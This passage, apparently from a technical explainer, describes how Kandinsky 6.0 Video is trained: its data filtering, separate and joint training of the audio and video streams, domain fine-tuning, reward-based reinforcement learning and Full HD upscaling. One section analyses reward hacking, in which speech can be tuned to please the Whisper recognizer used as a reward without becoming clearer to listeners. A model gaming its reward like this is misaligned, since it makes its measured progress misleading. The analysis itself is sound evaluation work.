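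Ovi's two streams also have the same width, so the links between them need no conversion between rows of different lengths, and the attention patterns that each stream learned separately are easier to preserve. However, this makes the audio stream as large as the video stream, even though it processes much less data. Low and colleagues say that each generation step is slow. They also found the picture slightly worse than that of the video model they started from, and attribute this to the narrower range of videos with sound used in joint training.

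Kandinsky and LTX-2 use a narrower audio stream. In Kandinsky this probably saves more memory than time, since fewer than one in 200 tokens is audio. The number of video tokens affects speed much more, which gives LTX-2 an advantage. HaCohen and colleagues measured 1.22 seconds per step for LTX-2 with 121 frames at 720p on an H100, against 22.3 seconds for Wan 2.2, a silent video model with 14 billion parameters. They attribute much of the difference to LTX-2's compact video latent. Strong compression can lose fine detail, but LTX-2 ranked third for image-to-video generation in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's public ranking in November 2025.

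LTX-2 also lets the user strengthen the link between the media during generation. For each stream, the model makes three predictions from the latent $x$, the text $c$ and the other medium $m$, and combines them:

$$\hat v=v(x,c,m)+w_c\,[v(x,c,m)-v(x,\varnothing,m)]+w_m\,[v(x,c,m)-v(x,c,\varnothing)]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the model works without that input. The last bracket is the difference that the other medium makes, and a larger $w_m$ amplifies it. HaCohen and colleagues report better synchronization with higher values of $w_m$, but each step requires three predictions instead of one.

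Kandinsky's clearest design advantage is its audio format. Audio sampled at 16 kHz can contain frequencies only up to 8 kHz, which is enough for intelligible speech but dulls cymbals and the metallic edge of a hammer blow. Low and colleagues acknowledge that Ovi flattens music and subtle differences in tone. LTX-2 outputs 24 kHz audio, but its autoencoder works at 16 kHz, so its vocoder has to synthesize everything above 8 kHz. However, LTX-2 produces stereo. Despite Kandinsky's wider frequency range, listeners in its developers' own tests preferred the overall audio quality of LTX 2.5, the successor to LTX-2.

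## Preparing the data and training the two streams

The developers took most of the training data for Kandinsky 6.0 Video from the collection behind its silent predecessor. They selected the cleaner part of it, extracted the soundtracks and used other AI models to write new captions. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* describes six datasets for pretraining, the long first phase in which the network learns in general what things look and sound like and how they move:

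| Dataset | Size | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50 million | The look of objects and scenes |
| Video scenes | 20 million | Movement |
| Audio tracks of 5 to 20 seconds | 40 million | Speech, music and other sounds |
| Video segments with sound | 7 million | The match between picture and sound |
| Starting images with captions | 116,000 | Continuing from a given picture |
| Russian cultural set | 1.2 million images, 530,000 scenes | Russian subjects |

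The upscaler has a separate set of 150,000 clips.

The Kandinsky 5.0 collection held more than 500 million images and 250 million video scenes, so the developers kept about a tenth of the images and a twelfth of the scenes. Their earlier filters had already removed near-duplicates, watermarked material, pictures full of text and scenes with hardly any movement. For version 6.0 they also discarded clips with unusual frame rates and clips that contained a cut. A model trained on clips with cuts may switch scenes in the middle of an action.

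The Russian cultural set covers Russian buildings, customs and historical figures, which are probably rare in the general collection. For the previous generation, annotators chose 768,555 images and 229,504 scenes by hand and described them in Russian. Software then translated the descriptions into English, with special handling for proper names. The set now has more than twice as many scenes. The developers used it in video pretraining and say they also added its images to joint training, but in their settings images make up 1% of joint training for Pro and none for Lite. They report no test of how well either model depicts Russian subjects.

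### Where the footage came from

*Kandinsky 5.0* describes the collection's sources only in general terms. The images come from "large online image repositories" and from open datasets such as LAION and COYO, which are large lists of links to pictures on the web. The video comes from "various open datasets and large video platforms". The developers don't name any of these platforms, state under what licences they used the footage, or say whether the people who filmed it or appear in it gave permission.

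Version 6.0 makes this gap more serious, because the 40 million audio tracks come from the same videos and contain people's voices and music. In their ethical guidance, the developers ask users not to imitate a person's voice to deceive or infringe intellectual property, but they don't discuss the rights to their own training material. The watermark filter keeps logos out of the generated clips, but it doesn't resolve the rights question, since footage without a watermark can still be protected.

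### Selecting clips with matching sound

Many videos have sound that doesn't match the picture, for example because a film is dubbed, an editor has laid music over a conversation, or the soundtrack lags. A network trained on such clips learns that voices need not match lip movements. The developers therefore checked the clips for the joint set with two automatic measures from *VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for generated video with sound.

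The lip-sync score measures a network's confidence that mouth movements match speech. The developers describe it as a scale from 0 to 5 and kept clips with people only if they scored at least 3. The other measure, desync, covers events in general, such as a hammer blow. A network called Synchformer estimates the time offset between sound and picture. Hua and colleagues apply it to the first and last 4.8 seconds of a video, which may overlap. *SyncDPO* (2026), which presents a training method for better synchronization, defines desync as the average absolute offset, so early and late sounds don't cancel each other out. Kandinsky's developers required a value below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

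If their unit is the second, as it is for MMAudio, the limit is about two and a half frames at 24 frames per second. It is strict compared with what generators achieve:

| Generator | Average lip-sync score | Average desync |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 2.66 | 0.72 |
| Veo 3 | 3.29 | 0.52 |
| Wan 2.5 | 3.67 | 0.46 |
| Threshold for Kandinsky's training clips | at least 3 | below 0.1 |

These averages come from tests by Hua and colleagues. The average clip from each of the three generators would fail the desync threshold, and Sora 2's would also fail on lip-sync.

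Clips without visible faces, which make up about a quarter of the joint set (some 1.75 million clips), didn't need a lip-sync score. It is unclear whether they had to pass the desync test. The developers first state that clips with audio-visual events had to pass it, but then summarize the result as clips that "either have good synchronization or contain no faces". If the summary is accurate, a close-up of a hand hammering could have entered the set with its sound out of sync.

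The filter probably also removed some good footage. When a narrator speaks over a shot of a silent listener, the voice doesn't match the visible lips, so the clip would probably score low. A model trained on few such scenes may tend to make whoever is on screen speak the narrator's lines. Users who want a voice-over may therefore need to check for unwanted lip movements or add the voice afterwards.

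The developers don't report how many clips each threshold removed, and they didn't train a comparison model on unfiltered clips. The argument for the filter is that a model plausibly learns synchronization better from better-synchronized clips. The later benchmark scores can't independently confirm this, partly because they use the same two measures.

### Captions from other AI models

To learn to follow prompts, the network needs a description of every training clip, but few videos on the web come with a good one. For images and silent video, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba wrote descriptions in Russian and English. A smaller Qwen3 model then rewrote each description at four lengths, from long to very short. The medium and short versions appear in 25% of training examples, and the shortest version is rare. Mixing the lengths helps keep the model from depending on long prompts.

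Captioning clips with sound took three steps. For a clip of a carpenter saying he has driven in the last nail, Gemma 4, a small model from Google, would first transcribe the sentence and enclose it in speech markers. A Qwen3 model would describe the clinks, the voice and the birdsong, with the description placed between audio markers. Finally, a Qwen3.5 model would combine both texts into one caption that also covers what happens on screen.

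The network also trains on any mistakes in these captions. If a transcript has "mail" where the speaker said "nail", the network gets the written word "mail" paired with the sound of "nail". Millions of correct examples can outweigh occasional errors but not frequent ones, and the developers publish no error rate for the transcripts or descriptions. They also don't state how much of the speech in the joint set is Russian, which would help predict how well the model pronounces Russian.

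Longer captions are useful only if the text encoder can process them in full. *Kandinsky 5.0* attributes the model's somewhat weak grasp of prompts mainly to the encoder's 256-token limit. Version 6.0 accepts four times as many tokens. Human judges found that Pro followed the visual part of prompts better than its predecessor, but the captions, the token limit and the later training had all changed, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

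### Training the streams separately, then together

Both model sizes went through the same training stages but for different numbers of steps. In each step, the network processes one batch of examples and adjusts its parameters slightly.

| Stage | Pro | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Audio stream, captions about sound only | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Audio stream, captions about picture and sound | 4,000 | 2,000 |
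| Video stream, captions about picture and sound | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Both streams together | 49,000 | 57,500 |
| Both streams, a quarter of samples with a starting image | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The audio stream started with random weights. Each batch in its first training stage contained 128 × 640 seconds of sound, or almost 23 hours, so Pro's audio stream processed about 680,000 hours over 30,000 steps. The 40 million tracks last between 56,000 and 222,000 hours in total, depending on their average length, which means the stream went through the collection between 3 and 12 times. In the next 4,000 steps, it learned to work with captions that also describe the picture, as joint training would require.

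Pro's video stream had already trained for 45,000 steps at SD resolution in Kandinsky 5.0, after earlier stages at lower resolution. The developers trained it for another 14,000 steps with the new captions while the audio stream was training. They started from the pretrained version of Kandinsky 5.0 because a fine-tuned one would have produced more attractive but probably less varied video. They don't specify when they used the 20 million re-captioned video scenes. These 14,000 steps used the captions from the set with sound, so the scenes may have been added later, as silent video in joint training.

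Training each stream alone first reserves the rare clips with well-matched sound for teaching the network how sound and picture fit together, such as a voice and moving lips. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this reasoning in *UniAVC* for their own model, which generates and edits video with sound. The network can learn what a voice sounds like from plain audio and how a hand moves from silent video.

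For joint training, the developers connected the streams with new cross-attention layers. Pro trained for 46,000 steps and then for another 3,000 at half the learning rate. Lite trained for 57,500 steps with a batch size of 256, which amounts to 14.7 million samples, about twice the size of the joint set.

Joint training can damage what each stream already does well, as it did with Ovi's picture quality. Pham and colleagues avoid this by freezing both streams and training only the links between them, which preserves each stream's abilities but prevents the streams from adapting to each other. Kandinsky's developers left both streams trainable and allowed batches that contained only audio, only silent video or only images, so that each stream continued to train on its original task. They kept the share of images very small, perhaps because too many images had slowed video training in Kandinsky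 5.0. They don't report the proportions of audio-only or silent-video batches, or compare their method with freezing the streams or training them jointly from the beginning.

The last 5,000 training steps added starting images. A quarter of the samples included a finished first frame, and the rest had only text so that the model could still generate video without a starting image. If the batch size was again 256, Pro was trained on about 320,000 samples with a starting image, almost three times the number of prepared images.

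In all the joint stages, the developers also removed the text from 10% of examples. This makes it possible to strengthen the prompt's effect during generation with the same kind of comparison that LTX-2 uses.

### Separate noise levels for picture and sound

During joint training, the developers drew noise levels separately for the video latent ($t$) and the audio latent ($s$).

Suppose that $t=0.9$ and $s=0.1$. The picture is almost pure noise, but the clinks are clearly audible, so the video stream can predict the moment of the blow much better by using the audio stream. With the values swapped, the audio stream can learn to place a clink when the hammer visibly lands. If both media always had the same noise level, a very noisy picture would always come with very noisy sound, and the video stream could get little information from it.

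Pham and colleagues describe the possible pairs of noise levels as a square. Training with a shared level covers only the diagonal, so the network is never trained on a clean soundtrack with a noisy picture, which is the case needed to create video for an existing recording. Kandinsky's developers likewise state that independent levels are necessary for making video from audio and audio from video, but the two modes they released do neither. Someone could try to add sound to a finished video with the open weights by keeping the video latent clean throughout, but the developers don't report how well this works.

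Independent levels also have a cost. In ordinary generation, picture and sound both start as pure noise and end clean, and if they lose noise at the same rate, the model stays on the diagonal. If training draws both levels evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that they differ by less than 0.1 is

$$1-(1-0.1)^2=0.19$$

Only about a fifth of the examples would then resemble how people mostly use the model. Pham and colleagues make the related criticism that independent noise levels produce training pairs with no fixed relation to the steps of generation. Their method derives both levels from one counter but keeps the video noisy for longer, because the smaller audio latent settles earlier. It also adds separate training tasks in which one medium is completely clean.

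Kandinsky's developers didn't compare independent noise levels for the two streams with a shared level. Independent levels provide more informative examples for training the links between the streams, but it's an open question whether this outweighs having fewer examples where both levels are equal.

### Fine-tuning on hand-picked scenes

A pretrained model imitates the average quality of its data, which includes much dull and badly lit footage. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers continued training on a few thousand excellent scenes. Software selected technically good material, human screeners checked it, and cinematography specialists judged the composition, the clarity of the sound, how well it fit the picture and, in speech scenes, the lip-sync. In a similar selection for Kandinsky 5.0, only about 3% of 93,296 video scenes passed under its strict rules. The developers don't give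 a figure for version 6.0.

They divided the scenes into eleven domains and trained a separate model on each:

| Domain | First stage: visual quality | Second stage: synchronization |
|---|---|---|
| People in action | 1,410 | 1,460 |
| People speaking | 493 | 1,069 |
| Cartoons | 550 | 998 |
| Animals | 591 | 840 |
| Nature | 214 | 668 |
| Food | 347 | 662 |
| Architecture | 147 | 474 |
| Music | 466 | 466 |
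| Technology | 139 | 368 |
| Interiors | 147 | 357 |
| Art | 159 | 307 |
| Total stated | 4,663 | 7,686 |

The developers say the second set adds speech and music. The number of speech scenes more than doubled, but the table shows no new music. The second column adds up to 17 scenes fewer than the stated total, so one of the figures is slightly off, but even 17 more music scenes would hardly count as an expansion.

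In the first stage, the developers froze the audio stream and the links between the streams and trained only for a better picture, so that a few thousand attractive shots would not degrade the sound. They stopped after 7,000 steps, when the picture looked best and the network had not yet begun to overfit, which means memorizing its examples and getting worse at everything else. The risk of overfitting is considerable with such small datasets. Even with one scene per step, the technology model would have seen each of its 139 scenes about 50 times.

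The second stage continued each domain model for 5,000 steps, now with all parts trainable. The audio parts had a learning rate ten times lower than the video stream, which again protects the sound. Both stages used a starting image in a quarter of the steps. The training objective in the second stage combines three errors:

$$L=0.85\,L_{\text{video}}+0.15\,L_{\text{audio}}+1.0\,L_{\text{face}}$$

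The face loss $L_{\text{face}}$ is the video error computed only over the part of the latent that contains a face. It corrects an imbalance in the ordinary video loss, $L_{\text{video}}$. If a face fills 5% of the frame, 95% of $L_{\text{video}}$ comes from the background and clothing, so the network can reduce its error by improving those areas while the lips stay wrong.

How much the extra term changes this depends on a detail that the developers leave out. If $p$ is the part of the frame that the face fills, and $L_{\text{face}}$ is an average over the face alone, an error in the face counts

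$$\frac{0.85+1/p}{0.85}$$

times as much as an equal error in the background. For $p=0.05$ this is about 24 times. If they average over the whole frame instead, the factor is only $1.85/0.85$, or about 2.2.

The face loss compares the predicted face with the real one without using the sound, so it measures lip-sync only indirectly. In a noisy latent, the correct mouth shape is often unclear, and the network has to infer it from the speech in the audio stream to reduce the error. The loss also covers eyes, skin and hair, so part of its effect is to make faces look better.

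None of the published tests measures the effect of these choices separately. People compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, and before and after distillation, but not before and after fine-tuning or with and without the face loss. The benchmark scores also come from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

### Averaging eleven models into one

At the end of the second stage, the developers had eleven versions of each model size. They combined them by averaging every parameter, a technique known as a model soup. All versions began from the same pretrained parameters $\theta_0$. If fine-tuning on domain $k$ changed them by $\Delta_k$, the final model is

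$$\theta=\theta_0+\frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=1}^{11}\Delta_k$$

Averaging the eleven versions keeps a change they all share, perhaps towards better lighting, at full size, but shrinks a change found in only one of them to an eleventh. This helps reduce overfitting, because the food model hasn't memorized the technology model's 139 scenes. The user also gets a single model and doesn't have to choose a version for each prompt.

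Some evidence for averaging comes from the previous generation, *Kandinsky 5.0*. Its nine domain models tended to overfit and produce visual defects, but their average was stable. In the developers' internal comparisons, the averaged model had better visual quality, more consistent motion and fewer defects than a model they had fine-tuned on all domains together, and it followed prompts equally well. They published no figures for this video comparison, and those models did not generate sound.

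Averaging could even hurt lip-sync. The model for speaking people counts as one of eleven, although it had 14% of the scenes in the second stage. Cartoons and other domains may contain speech too, but anything about lips that only the speech model learned keeps just one eleventh of its strength. The developers could have given that model more weight but chose equal weights, and they didn't report how well lips and voices matched before and after averaging.

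## Improving speech and synchronization by reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, Pro still made almost one error for every four words its characters spoke. The training objectives used up to that point are poorly suited to fixing this because they measure how far the network's predictions are from a real clip, number by number, and one garbled word changes few of those numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates finished clips, other networks score them, and training makes clips like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

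Zhang, Ma and colleagues developed the method for LTX-2 in *OmniNFT* (2026), and Kandinsky's developers adapted it to both of their models. The settings below are for Pro unless Lite is mentioned.

### Ten clips and eight scores

Suppose the prompt is the one with the astronaut, whose line has ten words. The model generates ten clips for it (Lite generates eight), each from a different array of noise. Nothing else in the process is random, so all the differences between the clips come from the starting noise. To save time, the model takes only 20 steps per clip. Prompts with speech come up 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, so more clips receive speech scores. The developers used only text prompts at this stage, without starting images.

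Eight automatic scores then rate every clip:

| Group | Score | What it rates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | HPSv3 | How much people would like the picture | 1.5 |
| Video | VideoAlign | Quality of the picture and motion | 1.0 |
| Audio | AudioBox Aesthetics | General quality of the sound | 0.5 |
| Audio | CLAP | Match between the sound and its description | 1.0 |
| Audio | Whisper | Correctness of the spoken words | 0.5 |
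| Synchronization | Desync | Time offset between sound and picture | 0.5 |
| Synchronization | AV-align | Agreement between sound and picture | 0.75 |
| Synchronization | Lip-sync | Match between lips and speech, scaled by intelligibility | 1.5 |

Zhang and colleagues used five of these. Kandinsky's developers added AV-align, which they don't define further, and the two speech scores.

Whisper is a speech recognizer from OpenAI. It transcribes the clip, and the word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words requested. The developers also use this rate to scale the lip-sync score:

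$$s=s_{\text{lip}}\,(0.5+0.5\,s_{\text{words}}),\qquad s_{\text{words}}=\max(0,\;1-\text{WER})$$

Here $s_{\text{lip}}$ comes from StableSyncNet, a network that rates how well mouth movements match the sound. Without the scaling, a video of an astronaut mumbling with perfectly synchronized lips would get the highest score.

As an illustration, take two clips that both have a lip-sync score of 0.8. In one, Whisper gets one of the ten words wrong, so the word error rate is 0.1. In the other it gets six wrong, a rate of 0.6. Their scaled scores are

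$$0.8\times(0.5+0.5\times 0.9)=0.76,\qquad 0.8\times(0.5+0.5\times 0.4)=0.56$$

Even complete gibberish keeps half of its lip-sync score, so the model can learn to match lips to sound before it speaks clearly.

### From scores to rewards

A score of 0.76 is good or bad only in comparison with what the model usually manages on the same prompt. Some prompts are simply harder than others. For each score $k$, the developers therefore compare clip $i$ with the average $\bar R_k$ of its group of ten:

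$$A_{i,k}=\frac{R_{i,k}-\bar R_k}{\max(\sigma_k,\;0.1)}$$

The result is the clip's advantage on that score. The divisor $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation of the score over the whole batch, puts scores with different ranges on a common scale. The minimum of 0.1 keeps tiny differences between nearly identical clips from becoming large advantages.

The developers then multiply the advantages by their weights and add them up separately for each stream. The video stream gets the sum of the video and synchronization groups, and the audio stream gets the sum of the audio and synchronization groups. In nearly half of the 1,400 LTX-2 clips that Zhang and colleagues examined, one medium was better than the group's average while the other was worse, so a single total could reward bad sound because the video was good.

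Each sum $A$, limited to the range from −5 to 5, becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r=\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{A/5+1}{2},\;0,\;1\right)$$

The clamp cuts off anything outside that range. An average clip has $A=0$ and a reward of 0.5.

To continue the illustration, let the group averages be 0.66 for scaled lip-sync and 0.65 for correct words, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.25, and let all other scores be equal. The clearer clip has an advantage of 1 on both scores. With the weights, its audio advantage is $1.5\times 1+0.5\times 1=2$, and its audio reward is

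$$\frac{2/5+1}{2}=0.7$$

The garbled clip has an audio advantage of −2 and a reward of 0.3. Although the two clips had equally good lip-sync, the scaling makes the lip-sync term account for three quarters of the advantage. Intelligible speech therefore matters much more than Whisper's own weight of 0.5 suggests. It also raises the clearer clip's video reward to 0.65, even though the video stream produces no sound.

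In the original OmniNFT formula, an advantage of 1 already gives the maximum reward. With Kandinsky's wider range, an outstanding clip can still get a higher reward than a good one, which is useful when the weights for each stream add up to about five.

All video tokens in a clip share one value of $r$ and all audio tokens share another, although the developers call $r$ a per-token reward. The reward therefore doesn't show which word was wrong, and the model has to learn that from many comparisons.

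### How the network changes

OmniNFT takes its way of updating the network from a method for image generators, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, introduced. The developers add noise to the latent $x_0$ of a generated clip, much as they did with real clips in earlier training. The current network then estimates the clean latent from the noisy one, and so does a slightly older version of the network. If these estimates are $\hat x_{\text{cur}}$ and $\hat x_{\text{old}}$, the error to reduce is

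$$L=r\,\lVert \hat x_{\text{cur}}-x_0\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert 2\hat x_{\text{old}}-\hat x_{\text{cur}}-x_0\rVert^2$$

The expression $2\hat x_{\text{old}}-\hat x_{\text{cur}}$ is the mirror image of the current estimate, on the other side of the older one. Pulling the mirror image towards a bad clip pushes the current estimate away from it. Leaving out a rescaling of the two errors, $L$ is smallest when

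$$\hat x_{\text{cur}}=\hat x_{\text{old}}+(2r-1)(x_0-\hat x_{\text{old}})$$

With a reward of 0.7, the target lies 40% of the way from the older estimate to the clip. If the latent were a single number, 2 in the clip and 1 in the older estimate, the target would be 1.4. With a reward of 0.3 it would be 0.6, the same distance in the opposite direction, and with 0.5 it would stay at 1. The method needs bad clips as well as good ones. Zheng and colleagues found that their image model collapsed when they trained it only on good examples.

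The noise levels come from the eight noisiest of the 20 generation steps. A clip's layout and timing take shape in these early steps, so the updates probably affect the timing of sounds and movements more than fine texture.

The developers did not change Pro's 29 billion parameters directly. They used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

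$$W'=W+2BA$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ has 16.8 million entries, while $B$ (4,096 × 16) and $A$ (16 × 4,096) together have 131,072. Across the whole network, the added weights total 199 million in Pro, or 0.69% of its parameters, and 47 million in Lite, or 1.57%. They are added to every linear layer in the blocks of both streams, including those in the cross-attention between sound and picture.

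A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the fine-tuned one. It is the squared difference between the two models' estimates, multiplied by 0.0001. Because this factor is so small, the penalty probably limits drift less than the small number of trainable weights does.

Finally, the developers kept the version of the model with the highest total reward, averaged over five training epochs so that a single lucky result wouldn't decide the choice.

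### Protecting the sound and emphasizing its source

In every block, the video stream draws on audio tokens through cross-attention, so when training corrects an error in the picture, the correction also travels back through these layers and changes the audio stream. Some of this is useful, because the audio stream has to supply good timing information. But its early blocks mainly build the sound itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that strong corrections from the video reach these blocks in LTX-2.

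To fix this, the developers damp the corrections on this path. In Pro, the first block passes none of the correction, the next ten pass 10% each, the next 39 pass all of it, and the last ten pass 30% each. The zones reported for LTX-2 did not work for Kandinsky, so the developers set their own by measuring which blocks matter for synchronization and how much of the video's correction leaks into the audio stream. Lite has fewer blocks, so it needed a different schedule. Anyone who applies the method to a new model will probably have to repeat these measurements.

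Kandinsky also differs from the original in damping the last ten blocks, which matter most for synchronization in Pro. Zhang and colleagues left the deep layers of LTX-2 undamped. When they tried damping deep layers instead of shallow ones, the scores for both picture and sound fell. Kandinsky's developers don't explain their choice and published no comparison with and without damping.

The other safeguard gives more weight to the parts of the picture that the sound comes from. Audio tokens attend most strongly to patches such as faces, hands and musical instruments, so the attention values can locate these areas without a separate detector. An error there counts up to 1.5 times as much as one elsewhere. If a face fills 5% of the picture and gets the full factor, its share of the total weight rises to

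$$\frac{0.05\times 1.5}{0.05\times 1.5+0.95}\approx 7.3\%$$

This is a mild adjustment. (Readers who compare the two papers should know that they use the labels A2V and V2A in opposite senses.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method by adding them to LTX-2 one at a time:

| Version | Sound quality (higher is better) | Desync (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 5.20 | 0.569 |
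| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 5.52 | 0.412 |
| With separate advantages | 5.40 | 0.322 |
| With damping as well | 5.92 | 0.334 |
| With region weighting as well | 5.72 | 0.269 |

Separate advantages and region weighting improved synchronization, while damping improved the sound. Each of the three also made one of the two measures slightly worse. Desync was also a training reward, so its improvement partly reflects training on the same metric used for evaluation.

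### Fewer wrong words

The developers measured word error rates before and after reinforcement learning. Their own speech test used 64 prompts kept out of training, with three clips for each. They also tested Pro on 100 Harvard sentences.

| Model and test | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, 64 prompts | 0.235 | 0.124 | 47% |
| Pro, Harvard sentences | 0.251 | 0.180 | 28% |
| Lite, 64 prompts | 0.179 | 0.127 | 29% |

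On the developers' own test, Pro went from more than two errors per ten words to a little over one. All three results are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.005 for the Harvard sentences and below 0.001 for the others. Lite spoke more accurately than Pro before this stage, and afterwards they were about equal.

However, the developers acknowledge that they measured the gain with Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognizer that had also supplied a reward. The model may have learned to speak more clearly, but it may also have learned habits that make its speech easier for Whisper to recognize without making it clearer to listeners or other recognizers.

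The Harvard sentences partly address this concern. The developers didn't write them, so the improvement isn't limited to the kind of lines in their own prompts. But the developers don't mention using a different recognizer for this test, so it doesn't show that the improvement would hold with another recognizer or a human listener. The test also covers only English. During training, the scoring models always received English text, even when the prompt was in Russian, and the developers don't explain how Whisper scored lines spoken in Russian.

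The developers used Qwen3-ASR instead of Whisper to recognize speech when they compared the finished models with LTX 2.5. It measured a word error rate of 0.117 for Pro, so Whisper is not the only recognizer that can transcribe Pro's speech. But they published no Qwen3-ASR result for the model before reinforcement learning, which leaves the size of the gain uncertain.

The measured improvement can depend on the choice of recognizer. In *RAWD-TTS*, a study of Russian voice cloning, Maslov, Borodin and colleagues (2026) also trained a speech model with Whisper-large-v3 as a reward. Word errors fell by 24% when measured with Whisper, but by 14% when measured with Qwen3-ASR, which was not used in training. If the same proportion held for Pro, its 47% reduction would be about 27%. This estimate is rough, because the RAWD-TTS model made far fewer errors to begin with. Still, it suggests that Pro's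 gain is real but smaller than Whisper's figures indicate.

Training a model to say the correct words can also make its speech less natural. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean speech model on two signals from Whisper, its character errors and a likelihood score. Character errors fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the speech became monotonous. In blind comparisons, the model's Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses, dropped from 1150 to 754. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes another side effect, in which models speak more slowly to get better recognition results. A five-second limit leaves little room to slow down a ten-word line, but a short line could still become unnaturally slow.

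Kandinsky's mixture of scores should offer some protection against reward hacking. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained one speech model repeatedly with different rewards. Training on some single quality scores ruined the speech while the score kept rising. Training on an equal mixture of word error rate and two naturalness scores did no measurable harm, according to listeners and an independent automatic score. However, none of Kandinsky's eight scores directly rates intonation, and the developers published no measurements of pitch or speaking rate before and after training.

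### What people preferred

Human judgments avoid the problem of evaluating the model with Whisper, which was also used to train it. The developers showed people pairs of clips made by Pro from the same prompt, one before reinforcement learning and one after, without saying which was which. On prompts centred on speech, people found the synchronization better after training in 41% of comparisons and better before it in 17%, with the remaining 42% tied.

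The developers say they usually collected about 200 comparisons or more for each question. With 200, the result would be 82 to 34, which is too lopsided to be chance. These comparisons are the best evidence that the stage improved synchronization, because the training used automatic measures of lip-sync and desync as rewards.

The same people also judged how well the sound followed the prompt, and were instructed to count wrong spoken words as errors. Most comparisons were ties, but no majority verdict favoured the earlier model, which is consistent with the direction of Whisper's measurements. The many ties suggest that the difference is often hard to notice, although a question about all the requested sounds is not a sensitive test for one corrected word.

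On general prompts, reinforcement learning also improved the video, with the largest gains in visual quality, motion and following the visual description. Sound improved less. Clips made from a starting image improved in a similar way and had fewer unwanted scene changes, even though this stage of training used only text prompts.

These comparisons can't show which part of the method was responsible, or how much the model would have gained from further supervised fine-tuning. Maslov and colleagues tested the effect of further fine-tuning on their speech model. Supervised fine-tuning for the same number of updates lowered the word error rate, measured with Whisper, from 3.18% to 2.94%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 2.42%. However, the supervised version stayed closer to the target voice.

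## Raising the picture to Full HD

Lite and Pro generate SD video, and a separate super-resolution model raises the finished clip to Full HD. A Full HD frame has exactly five times as many pixels as one of their SD frames. Plain enlargement can only fill the extra pixels with averages of their neighbours, which leaves hair, fabric and wood grain soft, so the model has to add plausible fine detail.

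According to *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, the upscaler receives the frames but not the prompt. If a user asks for a birch plank in the hammer scene, the word "birch" can influence only the SD clip, and the upscaler has to infer the close-up grain from the little detail visible there. But it needs no text encoder, and it works the same way for Lite and Pro. The soundtrack bypasses the upscaler and the clip keeps its 121 frames, so the timing between sound and picture doesn't change.

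### The path of one clip

The upscaler can enlarge a picture by a factor of 2 or 4, but Full HD requires 2.25. The first step is therefore to enlarge each 864×480 frame by about an eighth with bilinear interpolation, a simple form of averaging. The result is 976×544 pixels, because both dimensions must be divisible by 16.

The upscaler then encodes the whole clip once with KVAE, the Kandinsky team's own autoencoder. KVAE turns each patch of 16×16 pixels into one cell of 64 numbers, so the clip becomes 31 latent frames of 61×34 cells.

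Next, the program cuts the latent into nine overlapping tiles, three across and three down. Each is 24 cells wide and 16 high and covers the full five seconds. At its final size, the uncut clip would have 257,176 tokens, and every attention layer would compare about 66 billion pairs. The nine tiles have 47,616 tokens each and need about 20 billion comparisons per layer in total.

Two networks process each tile. The latent upscaler, a convolutional network with 763 million parameters, doubles the tile to 48×32 cells. The restorer, a diffusion transformer called SR-DiT with 1.4 billion parameters, then removes defects and adds detail. The developers built SR-DiT from a version of Kandinsky 5.0 Video Lite without the text layers.

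KVAE decodes each restored tile into 768×512 pixels. Where tiles overlap, the program averages them, giving each tile the most weight near its centre and very little at its edges. A final resize reduces the assembled picture from 1952×1088 to 1920×1080 pixels without cropping. Because the SD frame is proportionally slightly wider than Full HD, this squeezes the picture horizontally by about 1.2%, which few viewers would notice.

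The developers timed the process for a five-second clip on one H100:

| Target | Source | Tiles | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HD, landscape | 864×480 | 9 | 39.6 |
| Full HD, square | 512×512 | 9 | 24.7 |
| 2K, landscape | 864×480 | 30 | 130.8 |
| 2K, square | 512×512 | 25 | 68.7 |

These times include encoding but not the final resize. A landscape tile takes about 4.4 seconds on either route, because all landscape tiles are the same size when they reach the restorer. The 2K route enlarges the clip by a factor of four, to 3456×1920, then shrinks it to 2560×1440. On an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, the Full HD step takes about 96 seconds.

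### The KVAE autoencoders

KVAE's decoder turns every restored tile back into pixels, so it limits how sharp the result can be. *KVAE* (Shutkin, Parkhomenko and colleagues, August 2026) presents a family of autoencoders for images, video and sound. Both video autoencoders compress time by a factor of four. One shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and stores 16 numbers per cell, like the HunyuanVideo autoencoder in the base model. The other shrinks each side by a factor of 16 and stores 64 numbers per cell, which matches the upscaler's specification.

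Both store one number for every 48 in the original video, so the larger cells don't compress it more. But each large KVAE cell is already a token, while the base model has to combine four small cells to make one.

A common measure of how well an autoencoder restores a video is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

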